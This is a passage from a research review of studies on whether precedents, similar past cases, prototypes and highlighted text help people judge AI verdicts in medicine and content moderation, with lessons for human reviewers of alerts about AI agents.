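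Everyone in these experiments could read the digits, but in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) also tested people on Kannada digits, which they didn't know. The 96 participants always saw three neighbours. They identified 77% of the AI's errors on ordinary digits but only 43% on Kannada digits. They recognised nearly all of its right answers on ordinary digits and 90% on Kannada digits. Because everyone saw neighbours, the study can't show whether the neighbours helped or hurt. But they clearly didn't make up for not knowing the script, even though people were shown a standard version of each digit beforehand.

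People also didn't seem to notice when the neighbours weren't helping. They rated the neighbours' helpfulness at 3.71 out of 5 for errors on Kannada digits and 3.49 for errors on ordinary digits, although they caught far fewer of the Kannada errors. A reviewer who is new to a type of alert may likewise feel helped by precedents that differ from the alert in ways the reviewer hasn't learned to see.

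### Neighbours that change how people classify the item

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) found in *Won't you see my neighbor?* that neighbours can also affect what people think they are looking at. They showed 149 people 60 photographs, mostly of sports, and asked whether each was about baseball and whether an AI would say it was. After the first 20 photographs, one group also saw the four images that the AI's network represented as most similar to each photograph.

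The neighbours helped people predict the AI's answers. In the last block of 20 photographs, people with neighbours predicted 14.3 answers correctly, compared with 12.8 for people without them. The AI was right on 14 of the 20, so anyone who always expected it to be right would have scored 14, only slightly less than people with neighbours.

But people shown neighbours became worse at recognising baseball themselves. They classified 98.9% of the first 20 photographs correctly, then 92.4% in the second block and 93.4% in the third. The other group stayed at about 98% throughout. On one photograph, only 56% of people shown neighbours answered correctly, compared with 99% of the other group.

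Glasgow and colleagues deliberately chose many photographs whose neighbours belonged to the other class, so the effect would probably be smaller with ordinary neighbours. Still, deciding whether a photograph shows baseball is much easier than deciding whether an agent misused a password. A review tool could reduce the risk by asking reviewers to record what they think happened before showing them any precedents. The experiment didn't test this, because participants who were shown neighbours saw them while answering both questions.

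## Clinicians shown similar past cases

Medicine looks like a good setting for precedents because clinicians, unlike most of the volunteers in the bird and dog trials, are experts in what they are judging, and hospitals keep archives of past cases with confirmed diagnoses. The results so far are mixed. Clinicians became much more accurate when similar cases came with an AI's verdict, or when the diagnoses of the retrieved cases in effect supplied one. Similar cases without a verdict didn't help. In a small trial, adding examples to a prediction that clinicians already had made them more confident but didn't significantly change how much they relied on the AI.

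### Examples added to an AI's prediction

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) reported that small trial in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Ten sonographers estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first alone, then with an AI's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation based on prototypes, which are reference examples the model learned from its training data. Only the explanation changed between the last two stages, so this design comes closest to separating the effect of examples from the effect of AI advice.

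According to *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype models in medical imaging, the explanations raised the sonographers' confidence without significantly changing their trust in the model or their reliance on it. Some sonographers did worse with the explanations than without them. Ten people are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, and the explanations always came last, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result.

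A trial with brain recordings found a much larger gain, but participants received advice as well as examples. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and intensive care units use it to look for seizures. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked eight medical professionals, none of them EEG experts, to sort 100 recordings into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and "other". The group included a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors. They judged the same recordings twice, two weeks apart, once without the AI and once with it.

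With the AI, the eight participants saw the new recording beside a similar prototype, a real recording from an earlier patient with its pattern named, and a bar chart of the AI's probability for each of the six categories. Their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and all eight improved. They recognised 65% of the seizures with the AI and 45% without it. Practice probably explains little of this improvement, because the three people who used the AI first were still 20 percentage points more accurate with it on average, compared with 27 points for the five who used it second.

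The comparison condition was no AI, so the bar chart alone could have produced the whole gain. A third condition with the chart but no prototype would have settled this. Barnett and colleagues also didn't report separate results for recordings the AI got right and wrong, so the trial can't show whether prototypes help people catch errors. They chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, and the AI probably made fewer mistakes on these than it would in daily use.

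The prototypes have one advantage over similar cases that a separate search finds afterwards, because the model uses them to reach its verdict. It multiplies the new recording's similarity to each prototype by a weight that links the prototype to a pattern, then adds up the results. In one example from Barnett and colleagues, the three displayed prototypes have similarities of 0.911, 0.900 and 0.760 and weights of 0.430, 0.371 and 0.548. They contribute 0.392, 0.334 and 0.417 to the score, so the least similar of the three contributes most. A clinician can therefore see which past cases produced the verdict, but still has to decide whether they were the right cases to use.

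Newer systems often combine more kinds of support. In *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026), radiologists first judged 300 cases alone. They then described each lesion before seeing heatmaps, the top three results of a search for its risk category, and the AI's probability of cancer. Asking for a description first may stop the search results from influencing what the radiologist sees. But the radiologists saw all the support together, so this trial can't isolate the effect of the search results either.

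### A boxed region or an example X-ray

A study led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University directly compared example images with highlighted regions. In 2022, 220 physicians in the United States diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The group included 132 radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three quarters of the 220 physicians were residents.

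Each physician read a short patient history, opened the X-ray and then saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. One group also saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other group saw a typical X-ray of the condition the AI had named, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar. Physicians could accept the advice, change it or reject it. The advice was right on six of the eight cases and wrong on two, and the researchers randomly varied which two.

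| Advice and explanation | Right diagnoses | Average time spent on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, boxed region | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 19.0 seconds |
| AI right, example image | 85.3% (617 of 723) | 22.7 seconds |
| AI wrong, boxed region | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 19.6 seconds |
| AI wrong, example image | 26.1% (62 of 238) | 23.5 seconds |

Physicians did significantly better with boxes than with examples when the AI was right. When it was wrong, about three quarters of the diagnoses in both groups were wrong. Examples had a small advantage in these cases, but it could easily be chance, since a rough 95% interval runs from 6 points worse to 11 points better. Even if the advantage were real, examples would lead to more correct diagnoses overall only if more than about 75% of the AI's advice were wrong.

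When the AI was right, two of the eight cases accounted for much of the difference between boxes and examples. Physicians correctly diagnosed a rib fracture 64% of the time with a box and 46% with an example, and a hiatus hernia 97% of the time with a box and 80% with an example. Across the other six cases, the gap was about four points. A rib fracture can be a thin line in one corner of the image, and a box shows the physician where to look for it, which a picture of another patient's fracture doesn't do.

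The boxes also made physicians quicker to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification, and warn that it could worsen overreliance. Examples slowed people down by about four seconds, but there is little sign that they used the time to catch errors.

This trial compares the two formats, but no group saw the advice without an explanation, so we can't tell whether either format improved on the advice alone. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with either explained or unexplained advice. Balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on images with and without lesions) was 83.8% with explained advice and 79.1% with unexplained advice. Both groups found 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain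 must have come from fewer false alarms on healthy lungs. A trial with the same design could test whether example images also reduce false alarms.

The Johns Hopkins result also depends on explanations whose quality a working system might not match, because three radiologists prepared the boxes and chose the examples by hand. The examples all showed the diagnosis the AI had suggested, just as some of the bird trials showed only the predicted species. A physician who doubted the advice therefore had no examples of other diagnoses for comparison.

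### Twenty-eight labelled pictures and no verdict

Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, tested similar images without an AI verdict. Their 302 participants came from 41 countries, and 169 of them were board-certified dermatologists. Most of the others were dermatology residents or general practitioners. They sorted photographs of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, first alone and then with one of four kinds of support:

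- The AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses.
- The AI's probability that the lesion was malignant.
- Similar past images with known diagnoses.
- The share of 511 earlier human raters who had chosen each diagnosis.

With the seven AI probabilities, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. With similar images, it did not improve.

The way the software chose the images may explain much of this. It retrieved the four closest matches from each of the seven diagnoses, so every participant saw 28 small pictures and could not tell which diagnosis was likely by counting labels. Participants had to judge which group looked most like the new lesion, using an interface designed mainly for phones and tablets. The hotel review experiment, which showed one genuine and one fake review, had the same weakness. Both displays left out the computer's own estimate of which class matched better.

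This design separates the effect of similar images from the effect of a verdict, although participants also had a second look at each lesion. But it isn't a fair comparison of two explanations, because the probabilities were themselves advice. The AI's average accuracy across the seven diagnoses was 77.7% on the test images, so participants could have scored about that well by copying its first choice every time.

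Copying the AI's answer is dangerous when the AI is wrong, as Tschandl and colleagues showed in a second experiment with 155 participants. When they changed the AI's probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis, a median gain of 9.5 points became a median loss of 6.3, and experts were misled too. This experiment didn't include similar images, so it can't show whether they would have protected anyone. In the first experiment, the similar images came without a verdict, so there was no right or wrong advice to compare.

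### Retrieved diagnoses that amount to a verdict

Most medical search systems return the closest cases whatever their diagnosis, so the mix of diagnoses works as a vote. *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes PathSearch, a system that finds past microscope slides resembling a new one. For one slide of ductal breast cancer, it returned four ductal cancers and one lobular cancer. A pathologist who sees those labels has in effect been given a diagnosis of ductal cancer, by four votes to one.

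Four pathologists diagnosed slides before and after seeing the retrieved cases. Their average accuracy across the tasks rose from 68.0% to 86.0%. Their agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa, rose from 0.33 to 0.63. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

The pathologists may have made these large gains by following the majority diagnosis among the five retrieved slides, rather than by learning from comparing tissue. In separate tests of the software, the majority diagnosis was right for 92.0% of slides from a large cancer archive and 86.2% of slides from a prostate cancer collection, so pathologists who went with it could have improved about as much as these four did. They would also have agreed with each other more, because they would all have followed the same diagnosis. A stronger trial would give one group the slides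 and another group only the majority diagnosis.

Radiologists reading lung scans also did better with a search tool, but in a very small trial. *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* tested two residents and one expert on scans from 28 patients with scarring or inflammation of the lungs. Accuracy, measured on half of the patients, was 35.7% without the tool and 53.6% with it, a difference the study describes only as a trend. The tool's results matched the right disease pattern 73.4% of the time, so here too the readers may have gained by following the labels.

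The majority outcome among retrieved cases matters in the same way for alert reviewers. If a tool shows five past alerts and reviewers upheld four of them, that majority amounts to a second verdict on the new alert, and it may be wrong for the same reason as the monitor's. A reviewer who reads only the outcomes can't notice this shared error. Trials of past cases as explanations should therefore report how often the majority outcome alone would have been right.

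### Similar images with different diagnoses

Two cases can look alike and still have different diagnoses. Barnett and colleagues checked for this in their EEG archive by comparing each recording with the ten others that their model rated most similar. On average, 71% of those ten had the same majority label from experts as the recording. The figure was 87% for one common seizure-like pattern but only 31% for seizures, so most of the recordings matched to a seizure were labelled as something else.

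An alert archive could have the same problem if violations are rare and resemble ordinary work. Most of the past cases similar to a true alert would then be harmless, and a reviewer who relied on their outcomes would dismiss the alert.

Showing several similar cases makes it more likely that at least one has the right diagnosis. In *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (2026), the closest case had the right diagnosis 50% to 63% of the time, depending on the model, and the top five candidates included the right diagnosis for up to 81.3% of tumours. A pathologist still has to pick the right one, and the researchers have not yet tested whether the tool makes pathologists more accurate.

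People may also compare the wrong part of an image. Tschandl and colleagues found that their AI paid unusual attention to the skin around a lesion when it diagnosed actinic keratosis, a growth caused by sun exposure. Sun-damaged skin always surrounds these growths, but people tend to look only at the growth. Someone shown four similar cases could study all four growths and never notice the surrounding skin.

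Telling people about the clue worked better than leaving them to find it. After a lecturer pointed it out, 189 medical students recognised 47.3% of actinic keratoses, up from 32.5%. A review tool could similarly mark which facts a past case does and doesn't share with the new alert, if someone has worked out which facts matter.

### Time spent comparing cases

Comparing cases takes time, and people may stop doing it. In the skin lesion trial, participants spent an average of 16.5 seconds with the similar images, 4.6 seconds with the seven AI probabilities and 5.6 seconds with no support. They enlarged few of the small pictures, and fewer as the trial went on. The lack of improvement may be partly because people had stopped looking at the images, so it is weaker evidence of what someone who studied them patiently could learn.

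On the lung scans, the search tool cut the time readers spent on the scan itself from 104 to 54 seconds but raised the time they spent looking things up from 31 to 81 seconds, so the total stayed at 135 seconds. They may have read the scans faster partly because they had seen the same patients before. The tool seems to have appealed more to radiologists than to users in the skin lesion trial because radiologists already look up difficult lung diseases, and it replaced some of that work.

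An alert reviewer would probably need more time than any of these clinicians, because comparing two agent sessions means reading both logs or relying on summaries.

### Experts, trainees and rare diseases

Inexperienced clinicians have the most to gain from AI support and are also the most likely to accept it uncritically. In the skin lesion trial, participants with less than a year of experience changed their diagnosis 26.0% of the time after seeing the AI's probabilities, compared with 14.7% for those with more than ten years. These experts gained 13.4 points on lesions they had been unsure about but did not improve on those they had been confident about. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that confident experts should ignore the AI or not use it.

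Even so, experts may not reliably spot bad advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of the research, found that senior clinicians generally trusted AI less than junior ones did. But clinicians often couldn't tell which recommendations were wrong, and they performed much worse when the AI was wrong. The radiologists in the Johns Hopkins trial rated right and wrong advice further apart in usefulness than the other physicians did. That is encouraging, but usefulness ratings don't measure diagnostic accuracy.

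In that trial, whether boxes worked better than examples also depended on the physician's expertise. When the AI's advice was correct, physicians who weren't radiologists did better with boxes than with examples only if the AI reported high confidence, while radiologists did so only if it reported low confidence. The researchers suggest that radiologists were especially sceptical of examples that came with low confidence. The researchers had also paired low confidence with subtler example images and high confidence with textbook ones. A subtle example may give an expert a reason to doubt correct advice.

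Similar cases may be most useful to experienced clinicians who meet a disease they rarely see, because they know which differences matter but have few past cases of their own to draw on. *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* makes this argument for growths in and around the eye, which are so rare that most radiologists have little experience with them or struggle to remember what earlier cases looked like. *Mind the gap*, a review of image search in radiology, also names rare and complex conditions as a main use. An earlier study of mouth tumours, cited in the salivary gland research, provides some evidence for this. It found that case retrieval improved accuracy most for the tumour types with the fewest examples.

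## Online communities deciding by precedent instead of written rules

The clinicians in those trials could always overrule the retrieved cases. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested binding precedents. Reviewers of online comments choose which precedents apply, and those precedents then determine the decision. In four of five groups, people using binding precedents matched the group's own judgments more often than people using written rules did. When the same people saw the same precedents but decided freely, they did not do significantly better than people using written rules in any of those four groups.

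### One comment and fifteen past cases

One comment in the study invited readers to join a chat server for a game based on the series *Hunter x Hunter*. The invitation could be spam or useful to fans. A reviewer working from written rules would look for a guideline that covers it, whereas one using case law grounding would follow three steps.

First, software retrieves the 15 past comments closest in meaning to the new one. It does this by turning each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and comparing the lists. Second, the reviewer marks each retrieved comment as a precedent if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision, or as not applying if it differs in some critical way. Third, the software counts the past decisions on the precedents, and the most common one becomes the decision on the new comment.

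Suppose the reviewer marks five precedents. Moderators removed three of them, which were adverts for chat servers, and kept the other two, which were server links that fans had shared. The vote is three to two for removal. If the reviewer decides that one of the adverts doesn't apply because it was selling something, the vote is tied, and the outcome follows the marked comment closest to the new one. If the reviewer marks nothing, the procedure treats all 15 comments as tied and follows the closest one, even though the reviewer has judged that it doesn't apply.

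That last rule could let false alerts stand. In the earlier example of the agent that read a customer database, a reviewer who found the ticket would know that the alert was false. But if the archive held no past session with a similar ticket, the reviewer would have nothing to mark, and the alert would stand because of the closest past violation.

### The comparison with written rules

Chen and Zhang recruited 35 people from three Reddit communities to decide whether to keep or remove comments from their community, and 60 crowd workers to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. All the crowd workers had seen toxic posts. The researchers divided them by whether they had also been targets of such posts, because earlier research had found that these two groups give different ratings.

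Each person judged ten items, using either precedents or rules. The rules were the community's published guidelines or, for toxicity, instructions adapted from the original rating project. People in the rules condition ticked the rules that applied and then made their own decision. Decisions about comments counted as accurate if they matched what the community's moderators had done, and toxicity ratings if they matched the rounded average from earlier raters with the same background.

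The table shows differences in accuracy from the written rules, in percentage points.

| Group | People, binding precedents | People, precedents as examples only | Language model, binding precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, not targeted | +16.7 (p = 0.010) | Not significant (p = 0.635) | +23.6 (p = 0.004) |
| Crowd workers, targeted | +19.1 (p = 0.019) | Not significant (p = 0.360) | +20.8 (p = 0.006) |
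| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 (p = 0.045) | Not significant (p = 0.458) | +23.9 (p = 0.011) |
| r/Games | +16.0 (p = 0.029) | Not significant (p = 0.266) | +32.9 (p = 0.006) |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (p = 0.721) | +20.0 (p = 0.020) | +10.6 (p = 0.229) |

The Reddit samples were small. The r/Coronavirus result comes from a single batch of ten comments, with about three people per condition, so a gain of 23.3 points is about 7 decisions in 30. A strict correction for testing five groups would also lower the significance threshold to 0.01, and only the smallest p-value for people meets it. The results for the language model, a version of GPT-4, have stronger statistical support.

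### Precedents shown only as examples

The middle column matters most for review tools because a precedent-based explanation normally leaves the decision to the reviewer. Participants in the precedent condition went through the retrieved cases, marked the ones that applied, and then made their own decision, which could differ from the vote. They can't have ignored the precedents as completely as some clinicians ignored the small pictures of skin lesions, yet their decisions were not reliably better than decisions made from rules.

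With so few comments, the study could have missed a moderate gain. The pattern was reversed in r/AmItheAsshole, where free decisions beat the rules but binding precedents didn't. Chen and Zhang suggest that precedents may have worked differently there because the community's moderators are lenient, even about stories they suspect are made up. They don't report a direct test of binding precedents against free decisions, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

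Personal taste may be one reason for the difference. A participant might agree that three similar adverts were relevant, notice that moderators had removed all three, and still think the new one harmless. The vote overrides that opinion, which helps when the goal is to reproduce the moderators' decisions but would hurt if the participant had noticed something the moderators missed.

The gain may also come from asking reviewers a narrower question. *Setting Up a Content Moderator for Success*, a guide from TSPA, a professional association for people who work in moderation, describes two kinds of review form. On a "decision first" form, the reviewer chooses the outcome. On an "information first" form, the reviewer records what the post contains, and software works out the outcome from the answers. According to the guide, the second kind can make enforcement more precise but takes longer. Binding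 precedents work like an information-first form, whereas the rules condition in the experiment left the decision to the participant. The experiment therefore compared binding precedents with non-binding rules, and a fairer test would add a group whose ticked rules also determined the outcome.

The retrieved cases, rather than people's selections from them, may also explain most of the results. The study includes a benchmark in which software counts all the retrieved cases without anyone selecting from them, but it doesn't test statistically whether people's selections improved on that. If they didn't, an organisation could save the reviewer's time by skipping the selection step.

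Nobody in this experiment saw a monitor's verdict either, so it can't show whether precedents help people notice that a monitor is wrong.

### How many cases to retrieve

Chen and Zhang estimated the effect of retrieving fewer cases by discarding the marks on the more distant ones and recounting the votes. They found no consistent relationship between accuracy and the number of cases across the five groups, and no significant difference between one set size and the next, although they describe larger sets as beneficial in their summary. Accuracy seemed to level off at three to five cases for r/Coronavirus and for the crowd workers who hadn't been targeted, but was still rising at ten for r/Games. With one or three cases, accuracy was unpredictable, partly because sometimes none of the retrieved cases had the right outcome.

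*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer pattern in a system where software does all the voting. The social media company Xiaohongshu built it to classify posts that may stir up hostility between men and women. When the system retrieved 16 past posts instead of 4, the share of its "safe" verdicts that were right rose from 77% to 85%. Increasing the number from 16 to 24 changed its results by no more than two points.

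Reading 16 cases adds almost no time for software, but it slows people down. Participants in the case law experiment needed 30 to 45 minutes for the whole study, or roughly three to four and a half minutes per item, and most items were short comments.

### Agreement with past decisions

The Reddit part of the experiment counted a decision as accurate if it matched the moderators' decision, even if the moderators were wrong. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi et al., 2024) summarises two earlier studies in which moderators of large Reddit communities reviewed old comments. They disagreed with the actual outcome 28% of the time in one study and 26% in the other. If the same were true in these three communities, a moderator would reject about a quarter of the answers from a method that reproduced every past decision.

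Voting can correct some of these mistakes if they are independent. Suppose a new comment has five precedents that should all have come out the same way, and each has a 26% chance of being wrong. With independent mistakes, the majority will be wrong only about 11% of the time. If all five repeat one moderator's mistake, the majority will still be wrong 26% of the time, and the unanimous vote will look much more trustworthy than it is. Lu and colleagues advise against storing many nearly identical cases, because together they can overwhelm a vote without adding information.

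When precedents are binding, a single mistake can spread widely, as one did at Meta. The company keeps banks of images that reviewers have already judged, and software applies the stored judgment to every copy. *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), a paper from the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, describes a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that a reviewer wrongly added to one of these banks. The software then removed copies across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

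An old mistake can still spread when people make the decisions, but more slowly. If one reviewer wrongly upholds an alert and three others follow that precedent, the archive will contain four decisions to uphold. A fifth reviewer who investigates properly and dismisses a similar alert will then appear the exception. To prevent this, the archive could record which decisions reviewers made before seeing precedents, and count only those as independent.

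The archive should also record whether anyone disputed a decision. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. About one action in seven belonged to a case that moderators had decided in conflicting ways. When a bot acted first in one of these cases, it removed the comment 95% of the time, and people often restored it. An archive that kept only the first decision would preserve many removals that people later reversed.

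Even a correct decision can become a bad precedent when the policy changes. Lu and colleagues tested this with 50,000 posts, 10,000 of which changed category under a revised policy that added exemptions. When a language model kept using old examples, its precision on medium-risk posts (the share of its medium-risk verdicts that were right) fell from 64.6% to 47.6%. The voting system's average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, because its precedents had new labels. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 posts in its library needed relabelling.

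### The case for rules at platform scale

People who write a categorical rule weigh the competing interests once, and the rule then applies in the same way to every case of the same kind. For example, Meta had a rule that prohibited negative claims about a person's character, and used it to remove a comment in which a supporter of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny called another user a "cowardly bot". The Oversight Board accepted that this may have been consistent with a strict reading of the rule, but overturned the removal because Meta hadn't considered the wider context.

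Defenders of categorical rules would reply that thousands of reviewers with a minute or two per item can't weigh context consistently. A rule that is wrong for one political insult may still cause fewer errors overall than having reviewers judge each insult afresh. Rules can also make up for information that reviewers lack. Reviewers usually can't tell whether an insult is bullying or a joke between friends, so a platform can decide to act whenever the target complains. Precedents also tend to turn into rules. Once moderators have removed fifty similar adverts, it is easier to write a rule such as "no adverts for chat servers" than to keep looking up the earlier cases.

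But long rules still need interpretation. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,000 in Meta's. They then asked AI models to find harmful posts using either Bluesky's policy or examples of its past decisions. The best model did about as well with examples as with the policy. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that were right with the share of harmful posts it found, was 0.59 with examples and 0.60 with the policy. Only about 27 of the 1,000 randomly chosen posts were harmful, so this test couldn't have detected a small difference.

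The choice of examples made a larger difference. The models did best with typical examples of each kind of violation. They did much worse with the violations most similar to the post under review, which led them to flag too many harmless posts. This was probably because the search for similar posts covered only posts that Bluesky had moderated. The safe examples came from verified organisations, such as news media and government bodies, and were not chosen for their similarity to the post. A rude joke would therefore appear beside several similar posts that Bluesky had labelled as rude, but no similar posts that it had allowed. Human reviewers might also flag too many harmless cases if they see similar violations without similar cases that were allowed.

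Examples also cost more. The two commercial models cost roughly three times as much to run with examples as with the written policy.

Communities can use rules and precedents together. Chen and Zhang note that online communities already use cases both to write their rules and to argue about how ambiguous rules apply. For example, a rule against advertising can settle most comments about chat servers, and two precedents can show which links moderators treat as adverts and which they consider helpful. Their experiment didn't test this combination, since each participant worked with either rules or precedents. Testing it would be more realistic for alert reviewers, because a company that adds precedents to its review tool is unlikely to remove the policy.

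### Moderation API's casebook

Moderation API, a company that sells moderation software, has a casebook feature that uses a team's past decisions as precedents. The company's documentation describes how the feature is meant to work but isn't evidence that reviewers make better decisions with it.

According to Moderation API's *Casebook*, every time a human reviewer allows or rejects an item, the decision automatically becomes a case, but automated decisions don't become cases. Each case stores the content, the ruling, the reviewer's name, the date and the labels the monitor gave the item. It also shows how many later items it has settled. A team can start its casebook from the last 90 days of its decisions.

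When new content arrives, the software compares it with these cases. Moderation API's *How the casebook rules* describes two ways it can then decide without a person. If a reviewer has already ruled on exactly the same message, the software repeats that ruling. Otherwise, it looks for very similar cases and applies their ruling if there are enough of them and enough of them agree (96% in the documentation's example). A case counts only if the monitor flagged both items for the same reason, so a message rejected as spam is no precedent for one flagged as harassment. The software also requires more evidence to allow something the monitor flagged strongly than to reject something the monitor let through.

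An item the software can't settle goes to a reviewer, who can open a tab beside it. The tab shows the casebook's assessment of the item and lists the closest cases, each with its ruling and its percentage similarity to the item. The reviewer can click through to the original item behind each case.

If similar cases have opposite rulings, the software applies neither until a person resolves the conflict. That person can allow all such content or reject all of it, and the cases with the opposite ruling stop counting. The Moderation API documentation also describes a third option, keeping both rulings. Exact repeats of each message then follow that message's ruling, and similar new messages still go to a reviewer. A team can also delete a case, but the items it has already settled keep their outcome. For something like the Colombian cartoon, deleting the case would prevent further removals but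 would not restore posts already removed.

The design has some features that earlier experiments suggest are useful. Each case stores both the monitor's labels and the human ruling, so a reviewer can see where the monitor was wrong about similar content. But one reviewer's quick decision can create a case, so the rulings may not be adjudicated labels. When a reviewer opens the tab and follows the precedents, that decision also becomes a new case supporting those precedents.

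The casebook is mainly meant to reduce the number of items people review. When automatic rulings are on, reviewers mostly see items whose precedents are missing, few or in conflict. Conflicting precedents might still help, since they include contrast examples, but the most informative sets of precedents will rarely reach a person. The product's headline figure, the share of reviews that the casebook handled, measures work saved, not accuracy. The company suggests occasionally checking the flagged items that the casebook allowed. An independent check of those items would be the most direct way to find out whether the casebook corrects the monitor's false alarms or lets violations through.

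### How moderation teams calibrate their reviewers

Shared precedents can raise agreement without raising accuracy, so a team needs to measure both. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation* distinguishes the error rate (the share of decisions that a quality check finds wrong) from consistency (how often the same item gets the same decision when it goes through ordinary review more than once).

The usual way to find errors is to review a sample of decisions again. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) described weekly audits of reviewers' decisions, regular checks on the auditors, and weekly meetings with policy experts. New reviewers had at least 80 hours of live instruction, then practised on a replica of the review system. Afterwards they received a report on where they had applied the policies accurately and where they needed more practice.

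Teams can also slip items with known answers into the queue, which TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* calls reverse quality sampling. They can choose difficult cases and, if they include both violations and harmless items, calculate each reviewer's sensitivity and criterion. The items have to look exactly like ordinary work, which is hard when reviewers check a user's recent history or when an old post describes an emergency that has passed. Old items may also differ from what reviewers currently see.

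A precedent tool adds another difficulty because a planted item may already be in the archive. The tool would then show the reviewer the same item with its answer, and a product like the casebook might settle it before any reviewer saw it. For the test to work, the team would have to hide the item and its near-duplicates from the search.

To measure consistency, teams often use kappa, the score that rose when pathologists saw retrieved slides:

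κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In one of the studies that Koshy and colleagues summarise, pairs of moderators agreed on 77% of 222 comments, with a kappa of 0.46. Those two figures fit a team that gives one verdict about 69% of the time and the other 31%. Two such moderators choosing at random would both give the first verdict in 0.69 × 0.69 of cases and both give the second in 0.31 × 0.31, so

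chance agreement = 0.476 + 0.096 = 0.572

κ = (0.77 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) = 0.46

The moderators therefore achieved a little under half of the agreement possible beyond chance. In a queue where reviewers uphold 18% of alerts, the same 77% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.22. A target for raw agreement, such as the 95% that Lu and colleagues required of their 20 moderators, is easier to meet in such a queue.

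People can also have high agreement overall but disagree strongly about difficult items. The researchers who labelled the Bluesky posts agreed with a kappa of 0.81. But when two of them judged which of two AI models had made the better decision on posts where the models disagreed, their kappa was 0.27.

Settling disagreements can improve the rules as well as the decisions. When the two researchers who labelled a Bluesky post disagreed, Majumdar and colleagues had a third decide. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a process in which a senior expert settles each disagreement between experts who label AI answers, and the team also uses the pattern of disagreements to revise its instructions. If a disagreement goes to a larger group that can't agree either, the majority decides. Decisions that a team has settled this way make better precedents than one reviewer's first answer.

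Few teams could put every item to a panel, so Koshy and colleagues built a system that predicts which Reddit comments moderators will disagree about and recommends those for a vote. In simulations on a large set of toxicity ratings, sending a third of the items to a panel made decisions nearly as consistent as sending all of them. With a real community's rule and a smaller dataset, 60% of the items had to go to a panel to get a similar result. In an early design, moderators couldn't see others' votes until they had voted themselves. A team that wants independent votes would also need to hide precedents until then, because a past decision can sway a moderator just as a colleague's vote can.

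## Content reviewers given highlighted text or written rationales

The one clear advantage of highlighted text and written rationales over precedents is speed. Tagged phrases saved professional moderators about a second per post, and written rationales let people check facts in less than half the time they needed to read source passages. But neither format reliably helped people catch the AI's mistakes. Written rationales made people more likely to accept a verdict whether it was right or wrong. People were usually better at catching the AI's errors when they saw evidence without a verdict, or arguments for more than one answer.

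### Tagged phrases for Snapchat's moderators

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, asked 25 professional moderators at Snapchat to judge 2,400 posts each, 800 in each of three settings. In one setting, moderators saw only the post. In another, they also saw the policy rule the post supposedly broke. In the third, coloured tags marked phrases in the post and showed how each related to the policy, for example as the target of an insult or a dehumanising comparison.

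Moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on each post. The tags saved them 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, which adds up to about 18 minutes over 800 posts that would otherwise take four hours. The policy text saved no time, probably because these moderators already knew the rules. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they had looked at it only when in doubt, and 12% had ignored it. 60% had used the tags consistently, and 84% preferred the setting with tags.

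With tags, nine moderators became significantly faster, thirteen did not change and three became slower. The three who became slower had all worked with tags first, when the style of the posts was still new to them.

These tags are a best case for highlighting. Each tag gave a reason under the policy, whereas LIME's highlighted words show what moved a model's score. People had also written the tags, as part of an existing dataset. Calabrese and colleagues didn't use model-generated tags because the best available model scored only about 53% on a standard measure (F1), and frequent mistakes would have hidden the value of good tags.

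To make the task realistic, the researchers added some errors to the explanations and edited them by hand to look plausible. In each setting, 80% of the posts were violations with a correct explanation, 10% were violations with a wrong explanation, and 10% were harmless posts explained as violations. In one harmless post, the writer quotes an insult about women and answers "Shut up". The researchers deleted the original tag that marked this answer as a rejection of the insult.

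Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly, even on the harmless posts. The moderators made 2,000 decisions about harmless posts in each setting, so a large effect would probably have shown up. Misleading tags don't seem to have fooled these moderators, but the tags didn't help them recognise false alarms either.

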